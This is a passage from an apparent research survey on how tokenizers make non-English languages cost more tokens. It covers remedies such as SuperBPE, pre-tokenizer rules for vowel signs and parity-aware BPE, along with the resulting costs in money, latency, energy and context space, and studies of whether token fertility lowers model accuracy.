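In every row, B needs 23% more tokens than A. But if A has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and B has one of 128,000, both need 50,000 tokens. Arnett and colleagues applied this approach to real languages. They estimated how each language's token count falls as its vocabulary grows, calculated the vocabulary size at which it would reach a common target, and trained new tokenizers at those sizes. With these tokenizers, the variance in token counts across languages was about 15% of the variance with tokenizers of uniform size.

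Most commercial models use one vocabulary for many languages, so a developer would have to apply this before pretraining, by deciding how many entries each language gets. If the total size is fixed, extra entries for Burmese have to come from other languages, most obviously English, which has a low count. Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, so they have no evidence on whether answers would improve.

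### Merging across spaces

Ordinary byte-pair encoding never merges across a space, so a text can't take fewer tokens than it has words. This puts languages that use many short words at a disadvantage. SuperBPE, which Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, introduced for English, removes the restriction partway through training:

1. Run ordinary byte-pair encoding, with no merges across spaces, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, for example 180,000 entries.
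2. Lift the restriction and keep merging the most frequent pair until the vocabulary is full, at 200,000.

In the second stage, common phrases such as *by the way* can become single tokens. Allowing merges across spaces from the start works less well, because the algorithm wastes vocabulary entries on tokens that join the end of one word to the beginning of the next.

On English text, an ordinary tokenizer with 200,000 entries averaged 4.45 bytes per token. It could not have exceeded 4.68, the average word length in the test text, even with an entry for every word. The most efficient SuperBPE tokenizer of the same size averaged 6.63, so it used a third fewer tokens.

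Liu and colleagues also trained English models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using equal training compute. The best SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 tests, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary model, and needed 27% less computation in use. It did better on 25 of the tests, with the largest gains on multiple choice. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 70.6%, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary model. Some of the average gain may have come from training on more text for the same compute, since each SuperBPE token covers more text. The SuperBPE model with the shortest encoding, which switched stages at 80,000 entries, needed 35% less computation in use than the ordinary model, but its average score was only 3.1 points higher, compared with 4.0 for the best model.

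English users therefore gain from this remedy too, which makes its effect on the premium harder to predict. If English needs a third fewer tokens, another language's premium falls only if that language saves more than a third. Arnett and colleagues trained SuperBPE tokenizers for the other languages they studied and found lower average token counts, with less variance, at every vocabulary size they tried. But variance also shrinks when every count falls by the same percentage. If two languages at 40,000 and 60,000 tokens each save a quarter, they end up at 30,000 and 45,000, which are closer together but still have a ratio of 1.5. The share of spaces also continued to predict a language's token count at every vocabulary size but one. Superwords are therefore more likely to lower everyone's token count than to close the gap between languages.

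A developer has to choose SuperBPE before pretraining. Training the original version of the tokenizer took a few hours on 100 processors, which is little compute compared with training a model. Schmidt and Tanner (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, have since cut the training time more than 600-fold, to about ten minutes for a gigabyte of text. In November 2026, *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* extended multi-word tokens to many more languages. Its tokenizer also needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for English.

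### Words split at their vowels

Tokenizers can block merges within words as well as at spaces. Before any merging, a fixed rule cuts the text into pieces, and merges can happen only inside a piece. GPT-2's rule, which many later tokenizers copied, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari and many other scripts of South and Southeast Asia, most vowels are marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode doesn't class these marks as letters, so the rule cuts the word at each one. The word नेपाली ("Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, so it is cut into six pieces and takes at least six tokens.

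Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, encountered this problem while building a tokenizer for Nepali and English, when adding more Nepali text didn't change the token count. In a systematic test, they raised Nepali's share of the training text from 5% to 95%. The number of tokens per Nepali word changed by 1.7% under the old rule, which didn't accept marks as parts of words, and by 33.9% under a rule that did.

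They then trained pairs of tokenizers for five languages. The two tokenizers in each pair had the same training text and vocabulary size and differed only in the rule.

| Language | Minimum tokens per word, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks | Increase in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
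| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | 2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | 2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | 2.4% |

Tokens per word are a fair measure because each comparison runs two tokenizers on the same text. The minimum is the number of pieces the rule makes. Under the old rule, the trained tokenizers came within about 2% of it, so they had almost nothing left to merge. English takes slightly more tokens under the new rule because whole Nepali or Tamil words take vocabulary slots that English fragments held before.

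Fewer tokens also gave a better model in this case. Regmi and colleagues trained small models of 268 million parameters and measured bits per byte, a model's average error in predicting each byte of unseen text (lower is better). With the new rule, bits per byte for Nepali were 4.4% lower at equal compute. The model with the new rule also did better when both models were trained on the same amount of text.

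The rule probably accounts for part of the fall in premiums for Indian languages from GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's, since OpenAI's newer rule accepts marks. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by Srivastava, which found that GPT-4o's vocabulary cut the average premium for Indian languages from 8.0 to 2.1. Srivastava's study didn't connect this drop with the rule. OpenAI also doubled the vocabulary size, so we can't tell from the released tokenizers how much each change contributed.

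A good rule doesn't help much without enough training text. DeepSeek-V3's rule accepts marks, but its tokenizer needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, while Llama-3's, whose rule doesn't accept them, needs 3.76. *BHARATI* (2026) presents a tokenizer for seven languages. An early version was trained on no Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam text and fell back to bytes for all three. Adding text in those languages lowered the average across all seven from 10.6 tokens per word to 1.90.

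Developers can easily miss such failures. The standard check counts "unknown" tokens, but a tokenizer that falls back to bytes never produces any. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that TinyLlama, a small open model, produces no unknown tokens on Odia, yet 93.6% of its Odia tokens carry no word content.

A developer can adopt the new rule in a new model with a small edit, but Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models they classified on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face's software applies the letters-only rule by default in its byte-level setting. Arnett and colleagues trained their tokenizers with that software. If they kept the default, some of the differences they found came from this rule rather than from the languages.

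### Giving each merge to the worst-off language

Ordinary byte-pair encoding gives most merges to the language with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how the algorithm chooses:

1. Split a small parallel text with the merges learned so far, and count the tokens in each language.
2. Find the language that needs the most.
3. In that language's training text only, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols.
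4. Merge that pair in all languages, add it to the vocabulary, and return to step 1.

If the same sentences currently take 40,000 tokens in English, 46,000 in Turkish and 70,000 in Tamil, the algorithm picks the next merge to shorten the Tamil text, and keeps doing so until Tamil takes fewer tokens than Turkish. Only the small text used for counting tokens has to be parallel across languages.

The procedure can get stuck on a language that has reached the minimum number of tokens the splitting rule allows. Further merges can't reduce that number, but the language may still need the most tokens, so the procedure would give it every remaining place in the vocabulary. This would happen with Nepali under the letters-only rule. One variant therefore limits each language to twice its equal share of the last 100 merges. Another, the hybrid, chooses the first half of the merges in the ordinary way.

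With 30 languages and a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, the basic version reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007. Economists use this coefficient to measure income inequality; here, zero means that all languages need the same number of tokens. The average difference between two languages fell from about 13% of the mean count to about 1.4%. Token counts were already far more equal at the start than with most of the released tokenizers in the Indian audit, partly because the team had given languages with little text more than their natural share.

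The average number of tokens per sentence across all languages barely changed, so the languages that had needed the fewest tokens must now need more. English is probably one of them.

Foroutan and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters to check whether evening out token counts harms performance. Accuracy was higher with the hybrid than with ordinary byte-pair encoding in 14 languages, lower in six and equal in two. In English, it was 44.2% with the hybrid and 43.0% without. That difference was within the margin of error, as were most of the others. The test could hardly have detected an effect in some languages. In Bengali, for example, the ordinary model scored 25.0%, the same as guessing. The experiment also tested only hybrid variants, not the basic version with the lowest inequality. These results give no sign that evening out the counts makes a model worse, or better.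 A company has to apply the method when it builds a new vocabulary, but the finished tokenizer then runs like any other.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

All the remedies described so far must be applied before pretraining. Someone who already has a model and access to its weights can instead add entries to its vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a developer who added 32,000 entries for eight Indian languages to an existing vocabulary of 131,072. The developer kept the old English tokens because replacing them would have broken the link between each token and what the model had learned about it.

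A new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) tried to supply embeddings for new tokens without retraining the model. They added one token for each character missing from the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The simplest method they compared worked best on average. It set each new token's embedding to the mean of the embeddings of the pieces that had previously spelled the character.

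Churchill and Skiena then compared the model's final internal state before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The average over 12 languages was 0.81, with 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi and 0.62 for Amharic. These scores are hard to interpret because, as the two point out, a model that gave every sentence the same state would score 1, and because they didn't test whether the altered model still answered questions correctly. When the model writes, the new token competes with the old pieces for the same character. They suggest using the new tokens only for input, which would not reduce the number of output tokens, which are more expensive.

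One token per character is also a modest goal. GPT-4's tokenizer already comes close to that for Devanagari, yet Arimbur and colleagues measured a Hindi premium of almost 5. The method could help more with a script like Odia's, where a character may take three tokens.

Chaudhary also tried adding tokens for longer strings and retraining. Llama-3 and Qwen3 both use a milder letters-only rule that lets a vowel sign join the letters after it. Under that rule, new merges soon helped much less. The first 1,000 lowered Llama-3's premium for Nepali from 2.58 to 2.32, and the next 63,000 lowered it only to 2.20. Ten extended tokenizers for six scripts, released by other researchers, were all within 4% of the minimum their rules allowed.

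Changing the rule and adding 32,000 merges brought Nepali to 1.01 times the English count. Chaudhary proved that ordinary English text keeps exactly the same tokens, so English users would pay nothing extra. Further training on a gigabyte each of Nepali and English then gave these results for a small version of each model:

| Tokenizer | Nepali premium, Llama | Bits per byte, Llama | Nepali premium, Qwen | Bits per byte, Qwen |
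|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.58 | 0.471 | 4.42 | 0.501 |
| New merges, old rule | 2.2 | 0.483 | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| New merges, new rule | 1.01 | 0.509 | 1.01 | 0.570 |

Both models predicted Nepali best with the original tokenizer, even though it needed the most tokens. Chaudhary had expected them to do at least about as well with the new tokenizer. More training steps narrowed the gap but did not close it.

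Regmi and colleagues found the opposite, but they trained their models from scratch. A finished model has already learned Nepali in the old pieces and has to learn the new ones from very little text. Chaudhary trained on a few hundred million tokens and cites a study on computer code in which a model needed about 50 billion to recover from a change of tokenizer. Longer training might reverse Chaudhary's result.

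Anyone, including a university in Kathmandu, can extend an open model such as Llama, but only OpenAI can extend GPT and only Anthropic can extend Claude.

### Reading bytes directly

A model can also read bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary. This removes the advantage English gets from its merges, but languages still differ in how many bytes UTF-8 uses per character and in the length of the text itself. *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* found that some pairs of languages still differ more than fourfold in length on such models. Arnett and colleagues cite lengths of 3.5 times the English for Burmese and 3.9 times for Shan.

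A byte-level model would have to process nearly five times as many units for the same English text as a model using Llama-3's tokenizer, whose English tokens average almost five bytes. Some newer designs group bytes into longer patches before the main part of the model processes them, but Foroutan and colleagues knew of no study of whether this grouping is fair across languages. Another proposal replaces UTF-8 with a code that gives every character the same number of units. This would remove the disadvantage Burmese has from its three-byte characters, but a language that needs more characters to express the same content would still have longer sequences.

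## What the extra tokens cost in money, time and energy

Few people can change the tokenizer of the model they use, so someone has to pay for the extra tokens. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of using 22 languages with OpenAI's API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Most Indian languages with their own scripts cost nearly five times as much as English.

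They also found that summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English, counting both the article and the summary. The instructions were always in English, which probably lowered the ratio slightly.

The team then compared costs with socio-economic indicators for each language's speakers, as a rough guide to what people could afford. The more expensive languages tended to be spoken in regions where the API was already less affordable. This is a correlation, and it is based on a tokenizer that is now old. Arimbur and colleagues measured a Telugu premium of 8.32 on the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, so the early estimates may have been too low for some languages. The Telugu premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer is 1.94.

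### A monthly bill in rupees

Arimbur and colleagues also converted their premiums into money, using a hypothetical customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat has 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At GPT-4o's list prices ($2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), the monthly cost is $200 for input and $400 for output, or INR 56,640 in total at the exchange rate of 5 November 2026. They multiplied this total by each language's premium, which gave INR 102,829 for Marathi and INR 283,601 for Odia.

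These bills are hypothetical. The calculation uses assumed chat lengths and leaves out taxes and discounts. It also assumes that a premium measured on FLORES-200 sentences applies to customers' questions about refunds, that the bot replies in the customer's language, and that a Marathi reply has the same content as an English one.

The choice of model matters more than the choice of language. The table gives the monthly cost in thousands of rupees.

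| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 89.1 | 97.3 | 102.8 | 283.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.8 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

A company that moved its Odia bot from GPT-4o to Sarvam 105B would pay less than a tenth of what the English bot costs on GPT-4o. This calculation doesn't account for any difference in the quality of the answers.

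The cheapest model in English isn't always the cheapest in another language. DeepSeek Flash costs less than GPT-5 mini in English, Bengali and Odia but more in Hindi and Marathi, because its tokenizer splits Devanagari text into more pieces. (These are DeepSeek's peak-hour prices. It charges half as much off-peak, which would make it cheaper than GPT-5 mini in all five languages.)

Arimbur and colleagues note that a fixed block of English instructions would shrink the gap between languages. It shrinks the ratio, but the difference in rupees stays the same. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, and suppose that the seller offers half price on input it has already processed and stored, a discount known as caching. The costs on GPT-4o, again in thousands of rupees, would be:

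| | English | Marathi | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 56.6 | 102.8 | 46.2 | 1.82 |
| Instructions at full price | 103.8 | 150.0 | 46.2 | 1.44 |
| Instructions at half price | 80.2 | 126.4 | 46.2 | 1.58 |

Caching makes both bots cheaper, but it raises the ratio between their costs again, because it discounts only the part of the bill that was the same for both.

Exchange rates add to the cost where companies charge in dollars, as Somide points out for African developers. If the dollar became 10% more expensive in rupees, the English bot on GPT-4o would cost about INR 5,700 more a month and the Odia bot about INR 28,400 more. Sarvam charges in rupees, so its Indian customers don't face this risk.

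### Waiting for the answer

A model can process a prompt's tokens together but writes its answer one token at a time, so an answer with five times as many tokens takes about five times as long to write. Somide estimates a delay of up to 8.9 times the English one for text in N'Ko and 7.4 times for Amharic. Somide didn't time any model but applied the cost ratios to the wait, so these estimates have the same problem of counting tokens per word.

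Even with the right token premium, an estimate of cost or waiting time can be far off for models that write hidden reasoning before they answer. At fifty tokens a second, after half a second to start, a 300-token English answer takes 6.5 seconds and the same answer in Odia, at about 1,500 tokens, takes 30.5. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in English for both users, the waits become 46.5 and 70.5 seconds, a ratio of about 1.5. If it instead reasons in Odia for the Odia speaker, using five times as many tokens, that user waits almost four minutes and the ratio is nearly 5. The reasoning language also affects the price, since companies generally charge for hidden reasoning as output.

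Speed also changes with how busy the servers are, and a token isn't a fixed unit of computing work. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a paired comparison across languages, therefore proposes measuring latency and energy.

Someone who reads an answer as it appears may not notice that it is generated more slowly. At fifty tokens a second, English text arrives at about 2,500 words a minute, Odia at the equivalent of about 490 English words a minute, and Santali at about 180. Most adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so only the Santali reader would have to wait. A program that needs the complete answer before it can continue waits the full time in every language.

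### What fits in the window

A context window holds 1/*P* as much content at a token premium of *P*, which in 2023 prevented some uses entirely. The ChatGPT model that Ahia and colleagues tested had a limit of 4,096 tokens, including its answer. Putting worked examples before each task improved results in most languages, but most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one.

A window of a million tokens would still hold an Odia speaker's equivalent of about 200,000 English tokens on GPT-4o's tokenizer, or roughly 160,000 words, which is longer than most novels. The lost space matters more for small models that run on a phone and for long sessions in which a model has to keep track of everything said so far.

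### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost of training?

By one argument, the premium's effect on cost is much larger. Computation in a transformer, the design behind most language models, grows with the square of the text's length. A language that needs twice as many tokens should therefore cost four times as much to train on, and one that needs five times as many should cost 25 times as much.

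Only part of the computation grows that way. Each token passes through the model's layers, which takes the same work however long the text is. Each token is also compared with the other tokens in the sequence, a step called attention, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For an ordinary transformer, a standard estimate of the total is

computation ∝ *n* + *n*² / (6*d*),

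where *n* is the number of tokens in the sequence and *d* is the model's width, the length of each token's embedding. The two parts are equal when *n* is six times *d*. For a model with a width of 4,096, typical of a fairly small one, doubling the length has these effects:

| Tokens before doubling | Share of computation from attention | Cost after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 14% | 2.3 times |
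| 24,576 | 50% | 3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 3.95 times |

The claim is nearly right for a single sequence of a million tokens, but it is wrong for most training. Developers usually cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, such as 4,096 tokens. A language that needs twice as many tokens fills twice as many pieces, and each piece takes the same amount of computation as before, so the total doubles.

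Developers often train on a fixed number of tokens in a language, so a token premium doesn't raise their training costs. If the language takes twice as many tokens to express the same content, the model is trained on half as much content in that language and may learn less as a result.

### Energy

Most of the energy a request uses goes into generating the answer. *Green Prompting* (2025) found that energy use depended mainly on the length of the response and hardly on the length of the prompt. But *Towards Green AI* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) measured prompt processing and answer generation separately, and found that a more demanding prompt also increases the energy needed to generate the answer.

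Energy use can grow faster than the token count. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compares conversation and reasoning tasks using the model Qwen 3 32B on Nvidia's B200 chips. A reply in ordinary conversation took 95 joules, while a problem that required reasoning took 2,192, 23 times as much. The reasoning responses had about 11 times as many tokens, and each token took about twice the energy. Longer sequences take up more of the chip's memory, so fewer users can share the chip at once.

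This comparison is between tasks, but the same mechanism should apply to languages that need many more tokens than English. An Odia answer of 1,500 tokens is still short by these standards, so it probably doesn't use much more than five times the energy of the English answer. At the rate for conversation, the English answer takes about 45 joules and the Odia answer takes about 227, which would run a ten-watt bulb for about 23 seconds.

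Token counts alone could explain a language using 15 times as much energy as English, because the highest token premiums are about that size, but they couldn't explain a ratio of 180. For a ratio that large, the model would also have to write much longer answers, or the researchers would have to be measuring something other than energy per request. For example, a model that used 15 times the energy per request and was right a twelfth as often would use 180 times the energy per correct answer.

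### Is Chinese cheaper for programming?

*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim, made in a video with more than 2.6 million views, that prompting in Chinese saves up to 40% of tokens in programming. A bilingual engineer translated reports of 50 real software bugs into Chinese, and three models tried to fix the bugs in each language. The team reports that Chinese took 1.28 times as many tokens per task as English on MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 times as many on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 times as many on GLM-5.

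These three ratios almost certainly have nothing to do with Chinese. Some runs failed, so the number of tasks counted differs between the languages, and the differences match the token ratios exactly:

| Model | Tasks counted, English | Tasks counted, Chinese | English ÷ Chinese tasks | Reported token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 50 | 39 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 46 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
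| GLM-5 | 48 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the tokens per task by the number of tasks gives almost the same total for both languages. For MiniMax-2.7, both totals are about 14.9 million prompt tokens, and they differ by only 14 tokens. The totals for output and reasoning tokens also nearly match. Two separate sets of runs wouldn't agree that closely, so it looks as if both rows used the same total, divided by a different number of tasks for each language.

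A smaller test in the same study avoids this problem by directly counting the tokens in 23 of the bug reports. Chinese took 15% more tokens than English on GPT-4's tokenizer, 2.5% more on Qwen2's and 8% fewer on an older GLM tokenizer. None of these is close to a 40% saving. Even that would barely change the bill, because most of what a coding agent reads is code and program output, which are the same whether the programmer writes in Chinese or English.

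Ren and colleagues are right that the useful figure is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of tasks solved.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 18 of 50 tasks in English and 12 of 46 in Chinese. If attempts cost the same in both languages, a solved task costs 1.38 times as much in Chinese. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. This calculation also assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is too optimistic if the model fails on the same bugs every time.

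### Shortening the prompt

A developer can send less text instead of waiting for a better tokenizer. Prompt compression uses a small model to delete the words that seem least important before the large model sees the prompt. It would be most valuable in languages with a high token premium. In *Lost in Compression*, Lukauskas (2026) tested whether it works there, using 300 reading-comprehension questions in ten languages.

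A model can guess some of these answers without seeing the passage, so Lukauskas measured how much of the passage's value survives:

value kept = (score with compressed passage − score with no passage) ÷ (score with full passage − score with no passage).

GPT-5.4-mini answered 94.0% of the Lithuanian questions correctly with the full passage and 66.7% with no passage. When LLMLingua-2, a widely used compressor, cut the passages to about a third of their length, the model answered 69.3% correctly. The compressed passages kept about a tenth of the accuracy gain from the full text, compared with 57% in English. In Chinese, the model did slightly worse with the compressed passage than with none.

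Compression can widen the cost gap between languages if each is compressed only as far as it keeps the same share of its value. On Claude Haiku 4.5, English passages kept 82% of their value when the compressor was set to halve them, but Lithuanian passages kept 82% only when it was set to remove a quarter. Lithuanian starts at about 1.75 times the English token count and would be at about 2.6 times after both were compressed to this standard.

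The compressor's training seems to be the cause. LLMLingua-2 learned from English meeting transcripts what to delete, and two other compressors trained mainly on English had the same weakness. XProvence, trained on 16 languages, did not show it on GPT-5.4-mini. But a later version, retrained on translated text, deleted the entire passage for 92% of the Chinese questions at its more aggressive setting, without warning.

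A shorter prompt can also lead to a longer answer. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) describes a small Gemini model that sometimes gave very long answers to compressed prompts in other languages. Since output costs more than input, this can cancel the saving.

### Translating into English first

The same study tests another workaround for programmers, in which a small model on the user's own computer rewrites the prompt in English before sending it. This method did better than LLMLingua-2 with all three large models tested.

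Lukauskas tried plain translation on 60 questions in each of five languages. Translating the passages into English with a free translation model cut their token count by 35% to 44%.

| Language | Correct, original passage | Correct, translated passage | Tokens after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 93.3% | 91.7% | 60% |
| Finnish | 96.7% | 91.7% | 63% |
| Lithuanian | 98.3% | 91.7% | 57% |
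| Latvian | 91.7% | 83.3% | 56% |
| Estonian | 96.7% | 86.7% | 65% |

Translation reduced the number of correct answers out of 60 by one in Polish and by six in Estonian. The results would probably be worse on ordinary text, because the passages come from FLORES, which was originally written in English, and the translation model's developers built it around the same collection.

Translation took one to two seconds per passage on a laptop. That delay hardly matters for a company that processes documents overnight, but a person in a chat would notice it.

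The saving from translating a text into English also depends on who translates it. A developer who uses the same paid model for the translation pays for it to read the original, write the English version and then read that version. This costs more than using the original, unless the English version is reused in many later requests.

The test questions were multiple choice, so nobody had to translate an answer back. In a chat, output accounts for most of the cost. If the Marathi bot on GPT-4o translated only the customers' messages, it would save a third of the extra cost. To save the rest, it would have to answer in English and have those answers translated into Marathi, which would add a second delay and another chance of error.

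Translation can also add to the context that users have to supply. Once a Swedish question is in English, its language no longer indicates the country, so the user may have to name it.

### Who pays

A developer who uses an API sees the premium on the invoice and can absorb it, pass it on to customers or stop supporting the language. The last option is the hardest to observe because a company that decides not to offer a service in Odia, for example, never gets a bill for it.

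Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many tokens they use, and people who use a free service pay nothing. But extra tokens can reduce how much they can use the service, depending on how the company sets its limits. Ahia and colleagues noted in 2023 that most free tiers capped daily use at a small number of tokens. With a cap of 50,000 tokens a day and chats of the length assumed in the rupee example, an English speaker would get 41 chats a day, a Marathi speaker 22 and an Odia speaker eight. If the company limits messages instead, all three get the same number of messages and the company pays for the extra tokens.

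A model that runs on the user's own device has no bill or usage cap. But *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), on language models for the Global South, describes how the device's memory and battery limit such a model instead. For someone with a cheap phone and a poor connection, extra tokens then mean a longer wait and a battery that drains faster.

### Charging for content instead of tokens

Ahia and colleagues called on companies to make their pricing fairer between languages. The simplest change would be to charge by a unit other than the token, but the obvious alternatives also favor some languages. Burmese needs about 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so charging per byte would keep most of the gap. Charging per character would be much fairer to Burmese but would make Chinese very cheap, because one Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several English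 letters.

A company could instead keep charging by the token but divide the price by the language's premium. An Odia token on GPT-4o would then cost about a fifth of an English one. The company would still have to run the model for every token, so someone else would cover the difference. Suppose 90% of a service's content is in English and the rest is in languages with a premium of 2. If the company charged one price for the same content and kept its revenue unchanged, English users would pay 10% more and the others would pay 45% less.

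Discounts would also require someone to set the premium for each language, but the premium varies with the text (from 1.45 to 1.90 for German on Claude), and many messages mix languages or contain code. A published table of discounts would therefore overcharge some users and undercharge others, though probably by less than token prices do now for languages like Odia.

Charging for content would also let a company gain from a better tokenizer, because its revenue would stay the same while its computing costs fell. At a fixed price per token, a tokenizer that needs half as many tokens for Odia halves what the company earns from the same text. Competition may push the company to adopt it anyway, but speakers of a small language have few other sellers to choose from.

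## Whether languages that cost more also get worse answers

In 2023 Ahia and colleagues often could not fit helpful examples into their Telugu and Amharic prompts. Larger context windows have mostly solved that problem, but a model might also understand a text less well when the tokenizer cuts it into fragments, which a larger window would not fix. Two studies of African languages tested for this effect, and their results seem to conflict.

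### Fifty regressions

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from AfriMMLU, a professionally translated test in 16 African languages. It covers five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. OpenAI hasn't published the tokenizer of one of the models, o1, so they left it out of the token analysis. For each of the other ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line,

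accuracy = *a* + *b* × fertility,

where fertility is tokens per word and each data point is one language.

All 50 regression lines slope downwards. The steepest is for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word goes with an 18.5 percentage point drop in accuracy. The slope was statistically significant in 24 of the 50 regressions, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. Fertility, the number of tokens per word, explained at most 52% of the variance in accuracy, and under 10% in 14 regressions.

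Fifty downward slopes are much less than fifty independent confirmations, because every regression uses the same languages and most tokenizers split the same ones badly. The results also vary a lot between models:

| Model | Average accuracy, African languages | Points below English | Significant subjects (of 5) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 22.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 25.9 | 0 | 0 |
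| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 26.4 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 34.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.1% | 34.7 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6% | 25.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.0% | 40.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 37.0% | 40.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 33.0% | 29.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aya 23 35B | 23.5% | 33.9 | 4 | 1 |

The link appears mostly in the weaker models. In seven of the 12 results that stayed significant after correction, the model averaged less than 32% in the African languages, when guessing would give 25%. The 52% figure comes from one of these seven, Aya 23 on elementary mathematics, which averaged 25.8%. If a model is guessing in most languages, its tokenizer can have little effect on its accuracy. Each score also seems to be based on only about 100 questions, so chance alone can easily move it by five points.

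### A null result for GPT-4o

Somide compared tokens per word with GPT-4o's published scores in 15 African languages, averaged over AfriMMLU, a test of sentence inference and a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.039 (p = 0.891), which is practically zero. Some of the languages show why:

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|---|
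| Hausa | 1.35 | 69.1% |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 45.2% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 63.6% |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3% |

Wolof and Swahili have nearly the same number of tokens per word, but their scores are 37 points apart. Amharic has by far the most tokens per word and a middling score. Tokens per word is a poor measure of cost, as the Zulu example showed, but that doesn't explain the lack of correlation. For the nine languages with total token counts in Câmara's audit, the correlation between the premiums based on those counts and GPT-4o's scores is also about zero.

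The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For GPT-4o, Lundin and colleagues found a significant slope in only one of five subjects, and in none after correction. Their correlations for that model ranged from −0.29 to −0.50. Somide's correlation of 0.039, measured across 15 languages, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.54, which includes nearly all of that range. The sample is therefore too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship, although Somide argues that low statistical power doesn't fully explain the null result.

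With so few languages, the correlation depends heavily on how GPT-4o does in Amharic, which accounts for about 95% of the variation in Somide's ratios. Somide counted about nine tokens per Amharic word, while Lundin and colleagues describe Amharic's fertility (tokens per word) as intermediate. Their line for GPT-4o on microeconomics would give a language with nine tokens per word an accuracy below zero, so the two studies almost certainly counted tokens per word in Amharic differently.

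English may matter just as much. The statistics that Lundin and colleagues published imply 17 data points per regression, but there are only 16 African languages, so the extra point may be English. English has few tokens per word and high scores, so including it would tilt every regression line downwards. In Somide's figures, the correlation between tokens per word and GPT-4o's AfriMMLU score is +0.15 across the 14 languages in Latin script. Adding English, with the score of 88.6% that Lundin and colleagues measured, changes it to −0.17, though neither correlation is significant.

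Somide also concludes that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about quality. That doesn't follow from comparing languages on one model. A developer who moves from GPT-4o to Gemma to save tokens also changes the model, so they have to test Gemma's answers separately.

### Training text as a common cause

Languages with high fertility could score worse even if fragmented text did no harm. When training text is scarce, the tokenizer learns few merges for the language, which raises fertility, and the model learns little of the language, which lowers accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that a regression of accuracy on fertility can't separate this from direct harm by the tokenizer.

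The same idea could explain Somide's exceptions. Wolof uses Latin letters, so it avoids the heaviest fragmentation, but the model may have seen very little Wolof. Amharic's script takes many tokens, but Somide believes there is a fair amount of Amharic news and religious text online. This is plausible, but Somide didn't measure the amount of training text in any language, and OpenAI hasn't published it for GPT-4o.

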